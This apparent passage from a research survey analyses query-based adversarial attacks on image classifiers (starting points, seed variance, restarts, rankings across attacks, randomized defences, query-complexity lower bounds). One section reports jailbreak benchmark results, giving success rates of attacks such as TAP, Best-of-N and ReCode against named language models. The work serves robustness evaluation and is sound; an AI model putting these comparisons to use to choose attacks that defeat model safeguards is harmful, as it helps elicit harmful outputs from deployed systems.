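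Liu and colleagues argue that this works because models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. Their measurements only partly support this. On an attention-based ViT classifier, sensitivity and variation had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.93 in all three colour channels. On ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.9 in the two colour-difference channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which they found was by far the most sensitive. The pattern still started much closer to the boundary on ResNet-50, so something else must contribute there, perhaps the patches of equal sign.

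#### A good start for one search can be a bad start for another

To measure how much the starting point contributes to the whole attack, Liu and colleagues combined each start with two ways of refining it. Block search, used in RayS and ADBA, flips the signs in equal-sized blocks that shrink as the search proceeds. Pattern search, Liu and colleagues' own method, flips whole runs of identical signs in the starting pattern. The table gives the success rate within 500 queries for the ViT and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. For "Combined", the attack tests both the frequency pattern and a coloured-square pattern and keeps the nearer one.

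| Network | Search | Gaussian noise | Other picture | All values raised | Frequency pattern | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Block | 52.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| ViT | Pattern | 70.5% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| WideResNet-50 | Block | 16.5% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| WideResNet-50 | Pattern | 42.0% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% |

With pattern search, the combined start beat Gaussian noise by 15 points on the ViT and by 8.5 on the defended network. With block search on the defended network, the best start was the uniform one, which raises every value, and the frequency pattern did much worse. Unlike the uniform start, the frequency pattern has patches, and the fixed-size blocks cut across them, so flipping one block corrects some signs but undoes others that were useful.

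Distance to the boundary isn't enough to judge a starting point, because how much a shorter distance helps depends on the search that follows. The smaller differences in the table may also be noise. The paper's tests use 200 images, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Choosing a starting point can use up a small query budget. One version of the attack tests several block sizes on each image, which takes about 15 queries on ordinary networks. On ResNet-50, at an l-infinity radius of 0.05, this version fooled no images within 10 queries, while a version with a fixed block size fooled 37%. The version that tests block sizes fooled more images at budgets from 20 to 100 queries.

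#### The Square Attack's stripes

Score-based attacks start at or near the original image, so a better start helps them less. Andriushchenko and colleagues start the Square Attack by adding vertical stripes to the image because they found convolutional networks especially sensitive to them. On VGG-16 the median query count under l-infinity was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images for which the attack succeeded.

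They also tried other starts on ResNet-50 at an l-infinity radius of 0.05. The attack fooled every image from all of them.

| Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Uniform random noise | 91 | 26 |

The choice of start changed the mean query count by a factor of at most 1.25 and the median by 2.4. The difference between these effects was larger when the attack changed scattered pixels instead of squares. In that case, starting from stripes instead of noise cut the median from 132 queries to 48 but left the mean almost unchanged, going from 393 to 401. A good start greatly reduces the queries needed for easy images but does little for the hard images that dominate the mean.

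Under an l2 radius of 5, the starting point hardly changed the mean query count. The mean was 616 queries for the standard start (a grid of small patterns) and between 655 and 696 for stripes and two kinds of noise.

### How much the seed matters

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack with ten random seeds on 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 MNIST images. The MNIST classifier was adversarially trained. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the ten runs.

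| Network | Norm and radius | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | l-infinity, 0.05 | 72 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | l2, 5 | 638 ± 12 | 163 ± 8 |
| Defended MNIST classifier | l-infinity, 0.3 | 299 ± 47 | 52 ± 7 |
| Defended MNIST classifier | l2, 2 | 1,454 ± 71 | 742 ± 78 |

On ImageNet, the seed changes the mean query count by 2% to 3%, which is much less than the gaps between algorithms but matters for close comparisons. The l2 mean of 616 in the comparison of starting points is 22 queries below the ten-seed average of 638, so it probably came from a slightly lucky run. Compared with that average, the other starting points look only 3% to 9% worse.

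A stable average doesn't mean that the count for one image is stable. If the runs on different images are independent, the standard deviation of the mean over n images is σ/√n, where σ is the typical variation on a single image from seed to seed. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, so n is about 760, and

**σ ≈ 2 × √760 ≈ 55 queries**

The mean is only 72 queries, so a new seed can easily double or halve the count for one image. Under l2, the same calculation gives about 330 queries, roughly half the mean.

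The seed had a larger effect on the defended MNIST classifier, where the standard deviation of the mean query count across seeds was 16% of the mean under l-infinity. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that a lucky start or a lucky early change matters more on a more robust model. The small number of fooled images probably contributes too. The classifier kept 87% accuracy under this attack, so the mean covers at most 130 images. Robust accuracy varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. For defended models, a difference of 10% or 20% between two query counts may be due to chance, even when the accuracy figures are reliable.

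Results for decision-based attacks also vary by chance. In the ResNet-50 test by Liu and colleagues, HopSkipJump's success rate was 20.0% with a limit of 300 queries and 16.5% with a limit of 400. Raising the limit can't reduce the number of successes within the same set of runs, so each limit was probably tested with new runs, and chance changed the number of successes by at least seven out of 200 images.

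### How much the image matters

Averages in BlackboxBench barely change from one random set of 1,000 images to another, and the ranking of the attacks stays the same. Zheng and colleagues concluded that one such set, with one image from each class, is enough to compare attacks.

Some of this stability follows from the query limit and the number of images. If every count lies between 0 and a limit of 10,000, the standard deviation between images can't exceed 5,000. The standard error of a mean over 1,000 images is then at most 5,000/√1,000, or about 158 queries. That would be a small error for an attack that averages several thousand queries but a large one for an attack that averages 100.

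The number of queries needed varies widely between images, and some images resist every attack. Zheng and colleagues attribute an image's query count mainly to where the original lies relative to the target model's decision boundaries. Score-based attacks start from the original image, so it largely determines their starting point, and a new seed changes only the path.

The evidence that the hard images lie far from the boundary comes from plots of the boundaries around images from three groups: those that needed the most queries, an intermediate number and the fewest. The easy images were close to a patchwork of small regions with different labels. Each plot is a flat slice through a space with over 150,000 dimensions and shows only ten of the 1,000 classes, so the plots illustrate the explanation but can't prove it. The comparison for decision-based attacks also leaves out images for which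 the attack never found a wrongly labelled starting image, and these may be among the hardest.

### When restarting helps

The cause of a slow run determines whether an attacker should start again. In an invented example, an attack succeeds after 200 queries with probability 0.9 and otherwise stalls until it reaches the limit of 10,000. The mean count, with failures included at the limit, is

**0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180**

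Now suppose the attacker gives up on any run after 300 queries and starts again with a new seed. For a cutoff of T queries, the mean cost becomes

**mean of min(Q, T) / probability that Q ≤ T**

where Q is the count of a single run without restarts. The numerator is the average cost of one attempt, and dividing by the chance of success accounts for the repeated attempts. With T = 300, this gives (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 300)/0.9 ≈ 233 queries, about a fifth of the original mean. The success rate also rises from 90% to practically 100%.

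Restarting helps only if the seed caused the stall. Suppose instead that 10% of the images stall with every seed. The attacker then restarts 33 times on each of these images, uses all 10,000 queries and still fails, so the mean stays at 1,180. In a mixed case, half the stalls come from images that stall with every seed and half from unlucky seeds on other images.

| Cause of the stalls | Mean, no restarts | Mean, restart after 300 | Images that stall in two separate runs |
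|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1,180 | 233 | 1% |
| Half seed, half image | 1,180 | 706 | 5.3% |
| Image only | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10% |

With one run per image, the three cases have the same mean, median and success rate. Their results differ in a second run with a new seed (last column), but papers rarely report one.

Restarting can also raise the mean query count and make the attack fail on some images. If the slow images need 2,000 queries with every seed, an attack without restarts succeeds on all of them and averages 380 queries across all images. With a cutoff of 300, it never succeeds on the slow images, and the mean rises to 1,180. A cutoff below 200 would make the attack fail on every image. The best cutoff depends on how the counts are distributed on the target, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. BOSH avoids a fixed cutoff by comparing runs on the same image, so it doesn't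 stop every run on a hard image just because they are all slow.

Repeated runs on real models suggest that chance causes only a minority of failures. In the MNIST test by Xiao and colleagues, a single Sign-OPT run found adversarial examples within a radius of 1 for 49% of images. If every image had the same 49% chance on each run, 30 starts would have succeeded on practically all of them, but they succeeded on only 57%, and 100 starts succeeded on 65%. The 100 starts therefore succeeded on about a third of the images that the single run had missed.

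White-box PGD behaved much the same way on the defended MNIST classifier. At an l2 radius of 2.5, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured accuracy of 69.2% after one PGD run, 51.3% after 10 and 36.0% after 100. If each run had been equally likely to succeed on every image, accuracy after 10 runs would have been about 2.5%.

A single run of the Square Attack fooled the classifier on nearly all the images that had survived 100 PGD runs, so those images were not hard for every attack. Repeated failure with new seeds shows that an image is hard for that algorithm, but the image is hard in general only if different kinds of attack also fail on it, as they did on the hardest images in BlackboxBench.

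## Whether models keep their order when the attack changes

A model's query count depends heavily on the attack, but query counts could still be used to compare models if different attacks rank the models in the same order.

To test this, take two attacks and a set of models, and count the pairs of models that both attacks put in the same order. With k models there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so

**agreement = (pairs in the same order) / (k(k − 1)/2)**

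Identical rankings have an agreement of 1, and unrelated rankings have an agreement of about 0.5.

### Five ImageNet architectures

Zheng and colleagues ran the untargeted, l-infinity versions of BlackboxBench's query-based attacks on five ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3 are older convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 uses attention. The researchers ranked the classifiers by mean query count divided by success rate, a ratio that becomes infinite when an attack fools no images.

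For most attacks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 had the highest ratios, and ResNet-50 and VGG-19 had the lowest. The ratio tends to understate how hard the more resistant networks are to attack, but this is unlikely to change the result, because ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 tended to have both higher mean query counts and lower attack success rates.

Inception v3's rank changed with the attack. It was about as hard to attack as the modern networks, and sometimes harder, under Sign-OPT, Bandits, the attack by Moon and colleagues, and AdvFlow, which draws perturbations from a generative model. These four attacks search in quite different ways, so the exception isn't specific to one method.

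Zheng and colleagues attribute the ranking to the shape of the decision boundaries. They plotted the predicted classes on a plane through three random images. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 had many small, broken regions, while the other three networks had larger, more continuous ones. In a separate test on 12 networks, the modern families were as easy to fool as the older ones when the attacker could use the network's gradients. The ranking therefore shows how hard adversarial examples are to find with queries, not that the modern networks have fewer of them.

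Older networks with similar query counts can also change order when the attack changes. Ilyas and colleagues found that, under both norms, NES needed more queries on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, while Bandits needed more on VGG-16.

### Seven networks and five label-only attacks

Duwe and colleagues report enough numbers to calculate how closely the attacks agree on the order of the networks. They attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks and three adversarially trained ones. Their score adds up distances, so a higher score means a network is harder to attack. The table ranks the networks from 1 (easiest to attack) to 7 (hardest), and AT marks adversarial training. The Triangle Attack uses the geometry of triangles to pull an image towards the original, and (1+1)-CMA-ES is an evolutionary attack that tries one random change at a time.

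| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT | VGG-16 AT | ResNet-50 AT | ResNet-101 AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Triangle Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| HopSkipJump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| CGBA | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

DACES and the Triangle Attack agree on which network is easier to attack in all 21 pairs. Any two of the four attacks other than CGBA agree on at least 16 pairs. CGBA agrees with each of the others on only 12 to 14, not much more than the 10 or 11 expected by chance. All five attacks agree on 11 pairs, six of which include VGG-16, the easiest network for every attack.

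The attention-based ViT changes rank the most. It is the hardest network to attack with three of the attacks and the second easiest with CGBA. Duwe and colleagues point out that attacks that assume a particular boundary shape do badly when the real shape differs. CGBA's semicircular search may suit ViT's smoother boundary but not the broken boundaries of the ResNets.

Adversarially trained networks were harder to attack than their ordinary counterparts in 14 of the 15 comparisons, all except ResNet-50 under CGBA. The comparison slightly favours the adversarially trained networks, because they take 299×299-pixel images and the ordinary ones take 224×224. For the same average change per pixel value, an l2 distance is 299/224 ≈ 1.33 times as long on the larger images. If we divide the adversarially trained networks' scores by 1.33, they are still harder to attack in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

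Taking the lowest score that any attack achieved on each network, as the upper-limit view recommends, gives these results in thousands:

| Network | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained, corrected for image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79 | 128 | 96 |
| ResNet-50 | 108 | 170 | 128 |
| ResNet-101 | 114 | 185 | 139 |
| ViT | 103 | not tested | not tested |

Each trained network is still harder to attack than its ordinary counterpart, but ViT no longer looks harder than the ResNets. It scored high under the other attacks mostly because they suited it badly.

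### Adversarially trained models

Dong, Fu and colleagues tested eight CIFAR-10 models with three score-based attacks limited to 20,000 queries in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, the conference version of the benchmark described earlier. SPSA estimates gradients in much the same way as NES. NATTACK instead adjusts a probability distribution until most perturbations drawn from it fool the model. The table shows accuracy under attack at an l-infinity radius of 8 brightness steps, and includes the white-box attack BIM, a close relative of PGD, for comparison.

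| Model | BIM (white-box) | NES | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 56.8% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 48.3% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| Convex (training with a robustness guarantee) | 34.3% | 44.0% | 39.7% | 33.1% |
| ADP (several varied networks combined) | 12.2% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
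| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 23.5% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 48.6% |

An undefended network and a network defended with DeepDefense have zero accuracy under all four attacks. The seven models other than RSE keep the same order under every attack, although some tie at zero. RSE is well ahead of every other model under NES and SPSA, level with PGD adversarial training under NATTACK, and fourth under BIM.

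The query-based attacks ran with the same settings on every model. The ranking applies to one radius. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than PGD adversarial training under white-box attacks at a radius of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran a similar test with stronger defences and newer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, at a radius of 4 brightness steps. Every kind of attack succeeded far less often on defended models than on undefended ones. BASES, which searches over a group of surrogates, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81% of images. TREMBA, which trains a generator on surrogates and then searches its inputs with queries, fooled it on 90%. Against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, the success rates were 2.8% for BASES and 3.6% for TREMBA.

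The order is less stable among defended models. These are the success rates on three networks that all had the same kind of adversarial training and differ mainly in size:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 50.5% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Square Attack | 20.6% | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| SignFlip | 4.6% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| TREMBA | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| BASES | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

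The Square Attack, SignFlip and TREMBA rank the networks in the same order as AutoAttack, with the largest hardest to fool. ResNet-50 is the easiest to fool for BASES and for all ten attacks that transfer images from a surrogate without querying the target. For those ten attacks, the small ResNet-18 is the hardest. Their surrogate was an ordinary WideResNet-50, which probably resembles the two 50-layer targets more than it resembles ResNet-18.

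The four strongest single models, all trained with heavy data augmentation and pretraining, are too close to rank. The Square Attack succeeded on between 8.6% and 8.9% of images for each model, and the standard error of each rate over 5,000 images is about 0.4 percentage points.

A defence's design can also make it rank high under one kind of attack and low under another. The model that ranked second against AutoAttack combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Under BASES and several transfer attacks, it did worse than much older models with only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network is vulnerable because these attacks use ordinary surrogates.

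Changing the surrogates changes the gap between models even when their order stays the same. With ordinary surrogates, BASES fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81% of images and the top-ranked Swin-L on 1.3%, a ratio of 64. With adversarially trained surrogates, it fooled them on 17.9% and 12.6%, a ratio of 1.4.

### Models that give random answers

RSE's rank changes so much because it adds random noise inside the network, so the same image can get different scores on two queries. NES and SPSA estimate slopes from the difference between the scores of two nearby images, and the noise hides that difference. As with the curvature error in one-sided probes, the estimate then needs about 1 + b² times as many probes, where b is now the typical noise in the difference divided by the typical true difference.

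In an invented example, the scores of the two images differ by 0.02 without noise, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14, so b is about 7 and the attack needs about 50 times as many queries, even though the true slope is the same as before. An attacker who uses longer probes gets a larger true difference with the same noise, and so needs fewer queries.

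Random answers hurt HopSkipJump even more. One wrong answer among the 26 queries of its binary search permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the segment. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 26 are right only 0.95²⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. After a wrong answer, the attack's later steps start from a point that may be far from the boundary, where nearly all the probes return the same label.

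In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured the effect on an MNIST network by replacing a fixed share of its labels with random wrong ones. They also ran a version of HopSkipJump that sends each query three times and takes the majority label. The table gives the median l2 distance to the boundary, scaled by the image size.

| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
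|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Changing 5% of the labels almost quadrupled HopSkipJump's distance. Majority voting reversed most of the increase at 5% noise but much less at 10%, and it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. PopSkipJump reached the same distance at all three noise levels and used about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump when the labels were noisy.

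PopSkipJump keeps HopSkipJump's overall plan and changes three parts of it:

1. **Search.** It replaces the binary search with a statistical one that estimates both where the boundary is and how noisy the answers are. Each query goes to the point that should be most informative.
2. **Probe length.** It uses much longer probes, about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's on a CIFAR-10 image. On models without noise, longer probes made little difference to HopSkipJump's results.
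3. **Number of probes.** It calculates how many probes it needs, at the measured noise level, to match the accuracy that HopSkipJump would have without noise.

The calculation in the last step also shows how many extra queries noise really costs an attacker. If each label near the boundary is wrong with probability ν, the number of probes grows by a factor of

**1 / (1 − 2ν)²**

The factor 1/(1 − 2ν)² is 1.23 at ν = 5%, 1.56 at 10%, 4 at 25% and 100 at 45%. An attack designed for noise therefore needs few extra queries when the noise is moderate, but many more when it is extreme. At the highest noise levels that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested, an attack could take a million queries.

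The PopSkipJump paper also tested published defences that add noise to the input, randomly crop and resize it, or randomly switch off parts of the network. At each iteration, PopSkipJump got about as close to the original image as HopSkipJump did on the same network without the defence. The paper concluded that these defences add almost no robustness against decision-based attacks. This conclusion is about distance to the original image, and the defences still raise the number of queries.

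A query count on a randomized model is also hard to define. If the model mislabels an image 5% of the time by chance, an attacker who keeps sending the original image will get a wrong label after 20 queries on average, without finding any weakness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the point where the correct label and the wrong one are equally likely.

### Language models

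The same test can be run on language models, where an attack tries to make the model carry out a harmful request it should refuse. A query is one prompt and one response. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 attacks on five models, with a limit of 100 queries per request. It used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and another language model judged whether each response fulfilled the request. The mean query count includes each failure as 100 queries.

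| Attack | gpt-oss-120b: success | gpt-oss-120b: mean queries | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 22.5% | 85.7 | 85.0% | 27.5 |
| Best-of-N | 71.0% | 60.9 | 54.5% | 64.2 |

Under TAP, gpt-oss-120b looks far harder to attack than GPT-4o, but under Best-of-N it looks easier. This reversal is unlikely to be chance, because it appeared every time He et al. repeated the experiment with a second set of requests and with a different auxiliary model for the attacks that use one. Best-of-N uses no auxiliary model, but its success rate on gpt-oss-120b still changed by about five points, to 66.0%, in the second HarmBench run, so rerunning the same attack can shift the result by that much. The gaps between the two models were larger, at least 16 points in the first run.

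All 11 attacks succeeded less often on gpt-oss-120b than on the smaller gpt-oss-20b and on both Llama 3.1 models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. These are the only three of the ten pairs of models whose order was the same for every attack. GPT-4o's rank varied with the attack, from the hardest of the five models for Best-of-N to the easiest for an attack called CipherChat.

The ranking of newer models also changed with the attack. He et al. tested three of them on 100 requests with a limit of 20 queries. Some of the success rates follow. ReCode is their own attack.

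| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the hardest model to attack with TAP and Best-of-N but the easiest with ReNeLLM. The highest success rate of any attack was 85% on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini and 57% on Claude, where a variant of ReCode did better than the full version. By this measure, Claude was the hardest model to attack.

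#### The effect of the query limit

The query limit can change which attack succeeds more often on a model. On the smaller Llama model, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 queries and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Averaged over all five models on the second set of requests, the two attacks had the same success rate at 30 queries.

The limit can also change the order of models. Under Best-of-N with a limit of 100, the smaller Llama model looks easier to attack than the larger one by success rate (96.0% against 93.0%) but harder by mean number of queries (27.4 against 23.0). The mean over all requests depends on the whole success curve, so the larger model must have had the higher success rate at some lower limit.

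He and colleagues checked the stability of their results by resampling the requests 2,000 times, without rerunning the attacks. Each attack's success curve kept its general shape, but the ranges for some attacks overlapped at individual limits, so small differences there mean little.

### When an ordering can be trusted

Comparisons between models must at least use the same radius and query limit. A curve over several query limits is better because it shows whether two models change order as the limit changes. The attackers must also have the same surrogate models, or none.

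Using many attacks provides little more evidence than using one if they all share a weakness. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, ten transfer attacks ranked the three ResNets in exactly the same order, but all ten used surrogates with ordinary training. The Square Attack and SignFlip, which use no surrogates, gave a different order. Tests of a model with an unusual defence should include at least one attack designed to get past that defence, as PopSkipJump is for random answers.

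Even a large gap between two models under one attack can reverse under another. In Duwe and colleagues' ImageNet results, ResNet-50 came out 3.7 times harder to attack than ViT under CGBA, while ViT came out twice as hard as ResNet-50 under DACES.

In their CIFAR-100 results, ViT was the hardest of four networks for all five attacks, and its score was at least 1.9 times that of the next hardest. The other three networks, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, scored within 18% of one another under every attack, and their order was different under each of the five attacks.

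ViT ranks the same under all three attacks, but the ratio of its score to ResNet-50's varies widely. It was 2.1 under CGBA, 4.8 under DACES and 23 under HopSkipJump. If the attacks' scores differed only by a constant factor, these three ratios would be equal.

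## Whether any minimum query count belongs to the model alone

If different attacks give different query counts on the same model, one could take the smallest. Minimising Q(f, x, goal, radius; A, h, s) over every possible attack A, setting h and seed s would give C, the minimum number of queries that any attack needs. C would depend only on the model, the image, the goal and the radius.

### An attack that already has the answer

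If the model has an adversarial example x* for the image, the minimum query count over all possible attacks is one. One possible attack is a program that sends x* as its first query, whatever the target model, and it succeeds on this model in one query. The program exists even if nobody knows x*, so the minimum includes it.

Averaging query counts over many images doesn't rule out a program that needs only one query per image. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an l-infinity perturbation that changes every value by the full radius can be stored as 150,528 plus and minus signs, which take up about 19 kilobytes. A program could store these signs for 1,000 test images in about 19 megabytes and average one query per image. Another program could store the model's weights, run white-box PGD on any new image and send only the result.

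The minimum is therefore the same for an ordinary VGG-16 and an adversarially trained ResNet-101 on any image for which both have an adversarial example. In the formula Q = C + E, C is 1 and E is the number of extra queries that a particular attack uses.

Tuning an attack on the target, or reporting only its luckiest seed, gives the attack a weaker version of a stored answer.

### The same problem with hash functions

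Cryptographers have a similar difficulty with hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a string of n bits. Two texts with the same output form a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if finding one is infeasible. But Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that a short, fast program that prints a collision always exists. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits and only 2ⁿ possible outputs, so at least two of the strings collide, and some program has those two written into it. When people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that no efficient collision-finding algorithm is "known to man", and that condition is hard to define mathematically.

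The usual fix is to define collision resistance for a large family of hash functions instead of a single one. A random key picks the function, and the collision-finding program receives the key only after the program has been written. With 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys, no program of practical size could store a collision for each. Rogaway finds this approach unnatural for SHA-1, a widely used hash function, because the US standards agency that published it never indicated that it had picked the function at random.

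Rogaway prefers to leave collision resistance undefined and to prove theorems that give explicit conversions. One such theorem, for example, gives a method for turning any program that breaks a signature scheme into one that finds collisions in the scheme's hash function. Anyone who knew how to break the scheme would then also know how to find collisions.

Both repairs have counterparts for query counts. One is to choose the attack before the model, and the other is to consider only known attacks.

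### Fixing the attack before choosing the model

Let F be a family of models. The attacker knows the family but not which member is the target. The smallest worst-case count is then

**min over attacks A of (max over models f in F of Q(f; A))**

Replacing the maximum with an average over F gives the smallest average count.

Suppose each model in a family of 1,000 can be fooled only by a sticker in one of 1,000 positions, and the position is different for each model. For each model, some attack succeeds in one query. But any attack that must work on the whole family needs 1,000 queries in the worst case and at least 500.5 on average, because a failed query rules out only one position. If the attacker learns that the position is in the top half of the image, both numbers fall by about half, even though the target hasn't changed.

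This minimum depends on the family and on what the attacker knows. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) requires a single attack to find an adversarial example wherever one exists, for every model in a class and every set of n inputs, and defines the query complexity as a function of n.

### A lower bound for learning algorithms

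Głuch and Urbanke use a less demanding standard. Their family consists of all the models that one learning algorithm could produce from different random training sets. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the algorithm, the data distribution and the correct labels, but not the training set. An attacker who also knew the training set could train an identical model and attack that copy without querying the original, as long as the training involved no randomness.

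The attacker sends q queries to a two-class classifier and sees only the labels. They must then commit to one rule p that moves every input by at most the radius. The attack succeeds if p fools the model on at least half as many inputs as the best possible rule would. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attack succeeds on at least 99% of training sets.

Let π be the largest share of the possible models on which any single rule succeeds, and let κ be the share on which the attack may fail. Głuch and Urbanke proved that

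**q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/π)**

If each answer has two possible values, q answers can form at most 2^q different sequences, so a deterministic attack can end in at most 2^q different rules. Each rule succeeds on at most a share π of the models, so together they cover at most a share 2^q · π. This must be at least 1 − κ, where κ is the share of models on which the attack may fail. If the best single rule works on one model in a million and the attack may fail on 1%, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

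Głuch and Urbanke analysed a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, on data from two parallel line segments, one for each class. An attacker who must come close enough to the best possible result needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. The classifier's mistakes depend on local gaps between training examples, so a query in one place gives no information about distant places. They expect that an attacker could locate a straight-line classifier on the same data with two binary searches, however many training examples there were.

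#### How the bound compares with measured counts

For ordinary image classifiers, the bound is probably close to zero. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker can train any number of surrogates with the same algorithm on fresh data. In the Hybrid-Square test, an estimated 95% of adversarial images built on four surrogates transferred to ResNet-50. This definition requires only half of the best possible result. If transfer is about as good for most models in the family, one rule succeeds on nearly all of them, so π is close to 1 and the logarithm is close to zero. However, real surrogates usually train on the same images as the target, which is an advantage this attacker lacks.

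A second theorem by Głuch and Urbanke gives a bound that grows with accuracy. Let e be the model's error rate and η the share of inputs that have an adversarial example. They assume that, for any input within the radius of the data, the chance that a random training set leads to a wrong label is at most C · e. Then

**q ≥ log₂(η/(3 · C · e))**

ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ImageNet images. Even with η = 1 and C = 1, that gives a bound of about 0.5 queries. A bound of 10 queries would require an error rate below 0.033%. The Square Attack averaged 73 queries on this network under l-infinity, though the comparison is rough because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the theorem covers two.

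### Lower bounds from optimisation

Score-based attacks use zeroth-order optimisation, meaning they minimise a function F using only its values. The lower bounds on query counts in this field apply to families of convex functions, whose local minima are all global minima.

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) covers functions that are averages over random data. Each observation returns the function's values at two chosen points, calculated from the same random draw. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) covers bowl-shaped functions when each answer is only a noisy comparison of two points. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) covers deterministic methods that receive exact values. The table gives the number of queries needed to get within τ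 of the minimum in d dimensions, leaving out constant factors.

| Source | Each answer | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duchi and colleagues | Two values with the same noise | d/τ² |
| Jamieson and colleagues | Comparison, with Gaussian noise | at least d/τ² |
| Kerger | One exact value | at least d²/log d, for τ of order 1/√d |

Methods that can see noisy gradients need about 1/τ² queries in the first setting, so having only function values multiplies the number by d.

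#### How the proofs work

All three proofs consider many possible functions with different minima, and the method isn't told which function it has been given. Duchi and colleagues use linear functions whose slope in each of the d dimensions is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each wrong sign adds a fixed amount to the error, so a method must get most of the d signs right to come close to the minimum. A pair of noisy values gives little information about so many signs.

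Jamieson and colleagues place the possible minima at well-separated points and ask how many comparisons are needed to identify the right one. The number of points grows exponentially with d, so the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d. Comparisons are about as useful as noisy values, since the error falls at the same rate as the number of queries increases. This applies to label-only attacks because Sign-OPT's one-query test compares the distance to the boundary along two directions.

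In Kerger's proof, an opponent answers each query with a function value without first choosing a function. Each answer leaves many functions consistent with all the answers so far. If the method stops too early, two of the remaining functions have minima so far apart that no single point is nearly optimal for both. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proof, and Kerger verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. The previous lower bound was of order d, while a method from 1996 needs about d² queries, up to logarithmic factors.

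#### Why these bounds don't predict attack counts

An attacker doesn't need to get close to the minimum of F. For linear functions with a typical slope of at most G, on a ball of radius R, Duchi and colleagues' bound on the error after k pairs of values is

**error ≥ (GR/24) · min(1, √(d/k))**

Such a function can fall by at most GR between the centre of the ball and its edge. With fewer than d pairs, the bound on the error is GR/24, about 4% of that fall. By the flat-boundary estimate for ResNet-50 at an l2 radius of 5, an attack on a typical image needs only about 17% of the largest possible fall, so an error of 83% would be acceptable. The bound therefore doesn't rule out success after a single query.

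The proof of Kerger's theorem works for an even finer accuracy, τ = 10⁻⁷/√d, which is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a 224 by 224 colour image. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because they aren't convex.

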